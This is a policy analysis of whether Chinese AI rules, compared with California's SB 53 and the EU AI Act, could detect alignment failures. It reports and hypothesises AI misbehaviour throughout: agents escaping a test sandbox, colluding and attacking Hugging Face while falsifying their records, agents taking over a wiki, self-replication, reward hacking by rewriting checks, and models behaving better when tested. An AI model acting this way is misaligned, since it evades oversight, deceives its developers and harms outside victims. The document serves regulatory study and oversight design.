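TC260 had done some of the preparatory work in spring 2026 with a 90-page report on the safety of autonomous agents. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the report identifies 11 threats to an agent's ability to perceive, plan, remember and act, and gives countermeasures for each. Most of the threats are everyday operational problems, such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools, and failures that spread from one system to the next. The countermeasures include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which the newsletter reads as a sign of some concern about losing control.

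The report proposes eight new standards and gives six of them priority over the next one to two years. Their subjects include:

- testing and evaluating agents
- connections between agents
- cooperation among several agents
- classifying the uses of agents by security.

A general security framework for agents is first on the priority list, so it will probably be published first. Incident reporting is not among the subjects the newsletter lists. A standard on testing or classification could still help with reporting later, since officials could not compare companies' reports without agreed terms for what an agent did wrong.

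### The rules and policies of 2026

In May the CAC, the industry ministry and the state planning commission jointly issued "implementation opinions" on agents. *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026), a post on a security blog, dates them to 8 May. The opinions list "operational loss of control" among the security risks. They say developers should get better at discovering and blocking improper behaviour by an agent, intervening in it and recovering from it, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. According to the technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, the drafters gave a surprising amount of space to subjects such as risk warnings, traceability and human oversight.

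Officials would probably need another legal basis to punish a developer that ignored the opinions, because Chinese agencies normally use "opinions" to set policy and leave enforceable duties to rules and laws. Reuters, in an article carried by The Straits Times, writes that the opinions "require" these things of developers, but it mentions no duty to inform anyone after an agent misbehaves. A developer could do everything the article describes, from detecting the behaviour to restoring the damaged system, without telling the CAC.

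The ethics review measures, which the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued on 2 April, have more force. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up ethics committees to review AI projects before they proceed. Certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts. An earlier draft required a committee only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped that phrase.

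These measures matter for loss of control because they cover research, which the Interim Measures exempt as long as the public has no access to the model. A committee could ask how a laboratory would contain an agent that tried to copy itself. But the committee is not a regulator, and it reviews the work before it starts. If the agent copied itself six months later, officials who asked to see the approval might learn from it that the experiment existed.

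### Could the companion rules be a model for agents?

On 10 April, the CAC and four other agencies issued binding rules on "anthropomorphic AI interaction services", which have been in force since 15 July. The rules apply to services that offer continuous emotional interaction, such as an AI friend or partner. Providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, and they need a parent's consent for users under 14.

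Some of the duties apply only after a particular event. If a user seems to be considering suicide, for example, the provider must intervene with help and contact a guardian or emergency contact, but this duty does not require it to tell the state. The draft would also have required a person to take over the conversation. AI Safety in China expects the softer version to be easier for companies to carry out.

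The safety assessment is the part that might transfer to agents. A provider must carry one out when it launches the service, makes a major technical change or reaches set user numbers. The CAC's 2018 rules on influential online services were similar, but they referred to marked growth in users without giving a figure.

The second trigger would be the most useful for agents, because the rules on generative AI leave this point open. Giving a filed chatbot the ability to run programs and make payments would almost certainly count as a major change, and so require an assessment.

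A better trigger for agents than user numbers would be a new permission, such as the power to delete files or spend money, or a longer period of work without supervision. User numbers make sense for a companion app, where each additional user is another person who might become dependent or come to harm. But an agent with 40 business customers and full access to their servers could do more damage than one with a million users that only books restaurants.

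Even if the CAC adopted all of these triggers, some incidents would not require a new assessment. For example, an agent assessed in March might disable a customer's backup system in April to finish a job faster. If the developer had added no new permission, it would not have to assess the agent again. The 2018 rules offer a possible solution, because they also require a new assessment when the spread of unlawful information exposes weak controls. A similar rule for agents could require one when an unauthorised action exposes weak controls. The assessment would then work as a kind of incident report, provided the developer had to send it to the regulator.

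The companion rules currently do little about agents. They explicitly exclude productivity assistants, which likely include many of the agents that handle a company's files.

### The September warning and the ministry's benchmark

A few days before Framework 3.0 appeared, AI Safety in China (2026) ran the headline "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks". AIxBio risks are dangers from combining AI with biology, such as AI helping someone make a pathogen. Other senior figures were raising similar concerns. In July President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control". In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure.

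Warnings of this kind show companies and local officials what the leadership cares about, and may lead to inspections. But they don't give companies a reporting form or deadline.

The industry ministry's safety benchmark has a more technical purpose. In July 2026 a research centre under the ministry began recruiting companies and experts to help build it (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The benchmark will test generative AI for content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. Automated tools will feed a model many unusual inputs, and people will supervise the results.

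The benchmark is to cover 31 risks in five categories. The safety standard behind the generative AI filing also has 31 risks in five groups, so the lists are probably the same or nearly so. If they are, the benchmark will mostly measure what a model writes. Even "value alignment" may refer to whether a model's output follows "socialist core values", since violations of those values make up the first group in the standard.

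Chen mentions no requirement for companies to take the benchmark test or send their scores to anyone. But the centre said it wanted to support industrial compliance, so regulators may eventually expect a score.

### The US-China channel for AI incidents

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The agreement is in item seven of *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which also establishes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.

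The American text is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). As quoted by ChinaTechNews staff in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), it makes the same commitment in nearly the same words, but calls the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The two governments also differ slightly on the date of the next meeting, which Beijing said would take place "in" November and Washington said would take place "by" November.

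Neither text defines an AI incident or sets a deadline for a warning. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a channel for rapid warnings about serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Two days later, the governments were still developing it. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the channel would cover incidents involving either country's models and that the governments also planned to share good practice on testing.

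The agreement is between governments and places no duty on companies. It also leaves each government to find out about incidents for itself, which is the harder part. Lee (2026) points out in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither side agreed to slow anything down.

In August, Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese developer Moonshot, got around the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. This became public because researchers outside China were running the test. If the same thing had happened on Moonshot's own computers and damaged nothing, the Incident Reporting Measures would not have required a report. Chinese officials might then have had nothing to pass on to Washington, even if they were willing to use the channel.

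The channel could give China a reason to fix this. A government that has promised to warn another about serious incidents risks embarrassment if it learns of one from the other government. The CAC might therefore ask the largest developers, formally or informally, to tell it about escapes and similar events, but no such request has become public.

### Does Chinese guidance become binding?

Non-binding documents often become binding in practice. The clearest example is the safety standard behind the generative AI filing, which began in February 2024 as a technical document. It is still only "recommended", but companies can hardly file a model without following it.

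Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, expects regulators to use Framework 3.0 in a similar way. In a state television interview carried by 杭州网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen agreed that the framework isn't mandatory but called it a ruler that regulators can measure companies against. Geopolitechs likewise thinks, in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, that the main value of version 1.0 lay in preparing for more detailed rules.

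TC260 kept the keyword lists and test questions in the 2025 version of the safety standard but dropped the clause on AI that might deceive people or replicate itself. The parts that became binding in practice were those officials could check during a filing.

The government also did not include a duty to report loss of control in the Incident Reporting Measures or the amended Cybersecurity Law, even though both came after TC260 first described the risk in September 2024.

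A general AI law could still create a duty to report. A foreign ministry official said in August 2026 that China was speeding up its research into broader legislation, and by November it was preparing standards that would cover AI from development to deployment, according to the news summary site AiSeek in *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026). The reports gave no timetable. Within China, three groups of legal scholars have drafted AI laws, but two articles in state media in April 2026 argued against a unified law, partly on the grounds that it would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology.

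New tests for agents will probably become binding before any duty to report what agents do. TC260 already plans the standards, and the CAC could add them to the existing filing without a new law. To create a duty to report unauthorised behaviour, someone would have to decide which behaviour counts, how serious it has to be and whether the duty applies before a model is public.

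## Could these mechanisms detect an alignment failure?

China's reporting rules could bring some alignment-relevant failures to a regulator's attention, but mostly as reports of something else, such as illegal content, hacking or lost data. If a model deceived its testers but caused no damage, the regulator would probably never hear about it.

A failure reaches the regulator as what it is only if six conditions all hold:

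- The rules cover the system.
- Someone notices the behaviour and realises that nobody intended it.
- A reporting category fits the behaviour.
- The failure is serious enough to meet the threshold, if there is one.
- The company gains more by reporting than by staying silent.
- The regulator can tell from the report what the model did and why it matters.

If each condition held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, only about 26% of failures would meet all six (0.8^6). The 80% is invented, and in practice the conditions affect one another. For example, a company with no category to report under has less reason to look for the behaviour.

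Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found a similar dependence when they ran ten incidents through reporting criteria they had designed. The criteria relied on definitions of harm, and both the criteria and the definitions relied on data that someone held. The criteria failed to catch incidents when the data or definitions were missing.

### Do Chinese models behave this way?

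Tests run by Chinese researchers or on Chinese models have repeatedly found such behaviour. Shanghai AI Lab found a tendency to self-replicate in more than half of the 21 models it evaluated, and the study by Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile found frequent misbehaviour in eight of ten. Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the controls of a British test environment.

Chinese developers also have to deal with reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in training in a way its trainers did not intend. Wagner and Lindblad (October 2026) described in *AI Safety in China* how DeepSeek tries to limit reward hacking in agents. At least one large Chinese developer therefore treats it as a practical problem.

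Concordia AI, which publishes Wagner and Lindblad's newsletter, also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tests models independently of their developers. According to the newsletter, the headline finding of its report for the first quarter of 2026 was that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, Concordia AI announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform in July, so new tests may account for part of the rise. The headline findings also do not separate Chinese models from foreign ones.

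These results come from tests, many of which put models under unusual pressure, so they don't show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that no Chinese developer had disclosed an escape from its own test environment by late July 2026, and neither had Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral or xAI. KQED added that this did not mean no escapes had happened. Meta has since disclosed incidents of its own.

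### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented alignment-relevant failure with a real victim happened in the United States. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, agents broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine what the agents had done. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

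OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, but only inside the test. Many of them were given tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some tried to falsify the record of their actions.

OpenAI did not notice for about a week. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the sequence:

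| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | The main part of the attack begins |
| 11–13 July | The attack reaches its peak |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
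| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

OpenAI later admitted that it could have responded sooner based on some early signals. Anthropic then reviewed its own past cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations, according to the California State Assembly's hearing background paper, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Even well-funded developers can therefore miss serious behaviour until something prompts them to look for it.

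### What California's SB 53 covers

China's rules can be compared with California's SB 53, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. The California law requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to report "critical safety incidents" to the governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). It also covers models the developer has not released.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, lists four kinds of incident:

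- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes to or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that one incident involving a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring".

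The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it, and it must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Gomez and colleagues point out that this is the only one of the four that can apply before anyone has been harmed. Nothing in the Interim Measures or the Incident Reporting Measures resembles it.

A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The Interim Measures require no such summary from a laboratory that keeps its model private.

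### What SB 53 has produced

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. At a hearing on 10 August, a Cal OES official said the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The loss-of-control clause did not apply because nobody was known to have died or been injured.

It is less clear whether the deception clause applies. The law excludes deception only in a test designed to elicit it, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, though KQED writes that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Someone could argue that agents that falsified their records were trying to subvert the developer's monitoring, but they would also have to show that this materially increased catastrophic risk, and Cal OES evidently was not persuaded.

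At the same hearing, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. Reports to Cal OES are exempt from the state's public records law, so companies may have filed some without the public knowing. The state must publish anonymised totals, and Cal OES's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first annual report as due on 1 January 2027. China has not promised a public record of this kind.

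After the break-in, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In November the state's attorney general sued OpenAI, arguing that a lack of safeguards had led to the attack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) treats SB 53 as a first step and says California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

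### What the EU requires and what it has produced

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". This duty, in Article 55, is separate from the one for high-risk AI systems in Article 73, according to *EU AI Act*, a guide by Anantam IAS for Indian civil service candidates. A code of practice for general-purpose AI turns the duty into practical commitments for the companies that sign it. The code lists loss of control as one of four major risks, along with cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

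Naming a risk doesn't make every instance of it reportable. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes "serious harm to a person's health" and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Gomez and colleagues conclude that every category in the definition requires actual harm, with a partial exception for fundamental rights. If a model deceived its developer without hurting anyone, the incident would probably not qualify.

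The EU system has produced at least one publicly known incident report. On 7 September 2026 a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had sent it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The report concerned an incident in May, before the attack on Hugging Face, in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly ignored instructions and took over a German website. The agents left about 18,000 messages on DSEwiki, a site for programmers that anyone can edit (Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026)).

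The Commission confirmed OpenAI's report three days after Reuters linked the incident to the company. It is unclear whether OpenAI filed it before or after journalists started asking questions, or whether the law required it. Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026) says the incident stayed secret for weeks and that OpenAI admitted its incident reporting needed to improve. The case shows that a report about an AI system's own behaviour can reach a regulator, though press coverage may have contributed.

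In October, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about the summer break-ins because it considered the documents they had voluntarily disclosed insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The EU AI Act exempts research, and legal experts disagree about whether it covers failures during internal tests.

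| | China's Incident Reporting Measures | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Operators of affected networks in China | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models |
| Unreleased models | Covered if they damage a network, system or data | Covered | Disputed |
| Can deception alone be reportable? | No | Yes, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably not |
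| Usual deadline | 4 hours | 15 days | "Without undue delay" |
| Public results by early December 2026 | No reports; two penalties for failing to report | No reports; first totals due in January | One confirmed report |

China has by far the shortest reporting deadline, but of the three, only California has a trigger written for a deceptive model. That trigger did not lead to a report about the Hugging Face break-in either, so a better definition alone would not be enough.

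### Four failures under the Chinese rules

The table applies the six conditions to four failures. The first three are invented examples of common types, and the fourth is the Hugging Face break-in as if it had involved a Chinese laboratory.

| Condition | Model behaves better when it detects a test | Model cheats on its training tasks | Public agent exceeds its permissions | Agents under test break into another company |
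|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rules cover the system | Yes, if it is public | No, while it is private | Yes | Only the rules on network incidents |
| Someone notices | Unlikely | Likely, at least in part | Likely | Yes, perhaps the victim first |
| A category fits | Only for illegal content | No | Only if it harms a system or data | Yes, as a cyberattack |
| The threshold is met | Yes for illegal content, otherwise no | No | Rarely | Uncertain |
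| Reporting pays | Probably not | No | Rarely | Yes, once the victim knows |
| The regulator can interpret it | Only with further tests | Only with training records | Usually, if there are logs | Only with expert help |
| Likely result | A report about content, or nothing | Nothing | A customer complaint | A report about hacking |

None of the four meets every condition. The public agent and the break-in come closest because they affect people outside the developer.

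#### A model that behaves better when it detects a test

Suppose a chatbot gives unlawful answers to 2% of questions that look like a test, but to 15% of similar questions from ordinary users. It would score 98% in the safety assessment and pass, because the pass mark is 90%. If it behaved in the assessment as it does in everyday use, it would score 85% and fail.

Officials could find out whether a model behaves worse in ordinary use than in tests by comparing its test answers with a sample of real conversations. For example, they might find about 20 bad answers in 1,000 test answers and 150 in 1,000 real conversations. That gap alone would not prove that the model had detected the test, since real users might ask harder questions. To rule that out, officials would need to ask the same questions twice, once made to look like a test and once like normal use.

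The company would have to report the illegal answers under Article 14 once it discovered them, but it would not have to explain that the model behaved differently in tests. Disclosing this could cast doubt on the assessment behind the model's filing, so the company would have a strong reason to leave it out. The CAC might then receive an accurate report about the illegal answers but miss the more important failure.

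If the model hid a skill instead, such as an ability to hack, there might be no illegal answers to report.

#### A model that cheats on its training tasks

A developer might train a model to repair faulty software and reward it whenever the software passes a set of checks. The model could learn to rewrite the checks and leave the fault in place. Engineers would probably notice some of these cases, because the software would still not work. Forlini reports that OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but that some still slip through.

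The Interim Measures do not apply while the model is private, and cheating inside a training exercise harms no network or data. The company would therefore have no duty to report the cheating, and little to gain by volunteering information that could worry officials or help competitors.

Requiring developers to report every such case would probably be a mistake, because there may be too many for the regulator to read and most would be harmless. Regular summaries, like those that SB 53 requires on internal use, would be more practical. Developers could also file a separate report whenever the model reached systems outside the exercise. The agents in the Hugging Face case began by trying to cheat on a test, so this kind of behaviour can be an early warning.

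#### A public agent that exceeds its permissions

A traveller asks an agent to compare hotel prices, and the agent uses a saved bank card to book a non-refundable room. The traveller notices when the payment appears. The agent is offered to the public, so the Interim Measures apply, but it has produced nothing illegal and the traveller has broken no law. The booking probably has not harmed a network or data either.

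The traveller could complain to the company or to the CAC's section for AI complaints. The company would probably refund the money and correct the agent. It would have no duty to tell the CAC, even if the agent had done the same thing to 3,000 customers.

EU rules for the financial sector make firms combine related technology incidents that have the same root cause. Gomez and colleagues built a similar step into their criteria and found that it caught serious patterns in which each event looked minor. If China's rules worked this way, and if the CAC also counted unauthorised purchases as incidents, 3,000 unauthorised bookings at 2,000 yuan each would add up to a loss of 6 million yuan, which is above the 5 million yuan threshold.

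#### The Hugging Face break-in at a Chinese laboratory

If a laboratory in Beijing ran the same test and its agents broke into a Chinese model-sharing platform, the Interim Measures would probably not apply to the test. This is because the model that mainly drove the real attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

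The Incident Reporting Measures could apply to both companies, because the agents would have breached the platform's network and moved through the laboratory's own network without permission. Whether either company had to report would depend mainly on how much data leaked or how much money was lost. The catch-all for serious threats might also cover an attack by 700 agents, but a company could reasonably disagree.

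If the agents had broken into a foreign platform instead, the CAC could not have relied on a report from the victim. It would have depended on the laboratory, which might not have known what had happened. OpenAI took a week to find out, and the four-hour deadline does little good until somebody at the laboratory detects the incident.

Before the victim noticed the attack, reporting it would expose the laboratory to an investigation, while staying silent might have no consequences. Once the victim announced the attack, silence would be much riskier, because investigators might trace the attack to the laboratory and late reporting can increase the penalty. A prompt report could also earn leniency.

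The first report of an incident could easily give the wrong explanation. In July OpenAI said its models had attacked Hugging Face to look for the answers to a test. Five weeks later METR concluded that the attack had mainly been an attempt to learn how the test was scored. The difference matters to a regulator because stealing answers and tampering with an assessment call for different safeguards.

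To reach that conclusion, METR and Redwood Research, a research organisation, had three people at OpenAI for a total of six days. They studied about 1,300 records of individual agents, with help from AI tools that METR says are often unreliable, and used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits. The investigation still did not cover how well OpenAI had responded. A CAC official who received a form with "cyberattack" ticked and a short description of the cause could not do the same analysis without the records, the money and the expertise.

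### Reasons to think China could detect such failures

Chinese officials can test a model before the public uses it. Guangdong's officials get accounts with and without the company's extra moderation, so they could in principle give an agent a task and watch whether it exceeds its instructions. This access is valuable even if officials currently use it mostly to check content. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but it doesn't give the state an account on an unreleased model.

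Pre-launch access is limited by its timing, because a company may update a chatbot many times after filing it, and officials may not see each version. A model that can detect when it is being tested could also behave well throughout the review. Pre-launch access would help most in detecting failures that occur often under ordinary conditions, and least with rare ones that appear only after hours of unsupervised work.

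Inspection powers could make up for some of this. An inspector could use Article 19 of the Interim Measures to request the logs of every case in which an agent used a tool without permission. The company would find it harder to stay silent if it had to answer a direct question.

But the inspector has to know to ask. OpenAI had the relevant records in July and still did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A Chinese inspector who arrived on 15 July, the day before Hugging Face's announcement, would have had to find the attack among the records of tens of thousands of agents. Article 19 is also part of the rules for public services, so a laboratory could object to an inspection of purely internal research.

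The short deadline is an advantage when a company knows about an incident and the damage is obvious. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement on 20 July. A Chinese company in the same position would have had to report that day if the threshold was met, whereas SB 53 would have given it until 4 August if the incident was reportable. The extra 15 days or so could matter a lot if copies of the agents were still running elsewhere. But a short deadline doesn't help with an incident that meets no reporting threshold, and a company with four hours to write a report will be able to explain little about why a model acted as it did.

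China can also widen its categories fairly easily. The CAC writes its own departmental rules, so it could add a category to the incident form without going through the legislature. The form already has broad boxes, such as "abnormal incident" and "other", and a short notice telling large developers to use them for escapes and deception might be enough to start. The CAC could adapt Framework 3.0's description of unauthorised and deceptive behaviour into a definition.

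That is a reason for optimism about what the system could become, but it is weaker evidence about the system now because no such instruction is public.

### Reasons to think such failures would stay hidden

The research exemption in the Interim Measures is the most serious gap, because laboratories often have access to the most capable models first. A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and may never release it.

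Defenders of the exemption can reply that laboratories test dangerous behaviour on purpose, and may test less if they have to report every bad result to the police or the CAC. The network rules and the ethics reviews also cover some research. The risk of less testing is a good argument against requiring reports of every result, but a narrower duty could cover only behaviour that reached systems outside the test. California's law covers unreleased models without banning tests of dangerous behaviour, and its exception for tests designed to elicit deception addresses much the same concern.

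Another problem is that the standard behind the filing tests what a model writes, so a model can pass without anyone giving it a tool, a long task or a reason to deceive. Text tests could still reveal some lies if an assessor asked a model what it had just done and compared the answer with the logs. TC260's planned standards for agents may add tests of actions. Until officials require such tests, a pass is weak evidence of what an agent will do with access to a company's files.

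Thresholds based on harm are harder to criticise, because California and the EU mostly use them too, and they spare officials thousands of trivial reports. But the damage from an alignment-relevant failure may come long after the first signs, or may depend on luck. For example, an agent that breaks into an empty test server may have behaved in exactly the same way as one that breaks into a hospital.

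Other fields act on some events that have caused little or no harm. Gomez and colleagues cite the rule that countries must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. Aviation authorities investigate near misses without assigning blame. Under the criteria that Gomez and colleagues designed, loss of developer control triggers an alarm before any harm is confirmed. They chose the ten incidents themselves, so their exercise cannot show how many real failures such a rule would catch. But the precedents suggest that a regulator can keep a high threshold for most incidents and make a short list of exceptions.

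China could detect an alignment failure by requiring a report whenever a model leaves its test environment without permission, disables monitoring or copies itself to an outside machine. Each event is specific enough for an engineer to recognise. Deception would be harder to define, because models often make false statements by mistake.

The CAC can detect a failure even if reports are kept secret. Companies may also be more candid and more willing to report a failure if competitors and customers can't read the reports. California also keeps individual reports confidential.

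Reporting incidents only to a regulator makes detection harder for everyone else, because developers cannot check their own systems for a failure they have never heard about. Anthropic found its three incidents only after OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after Hugging Face announced the breach, and three days later found evidence that its own agents were responsible. If Hugging Face had told only a regulator, both discoveries might have taken longer.
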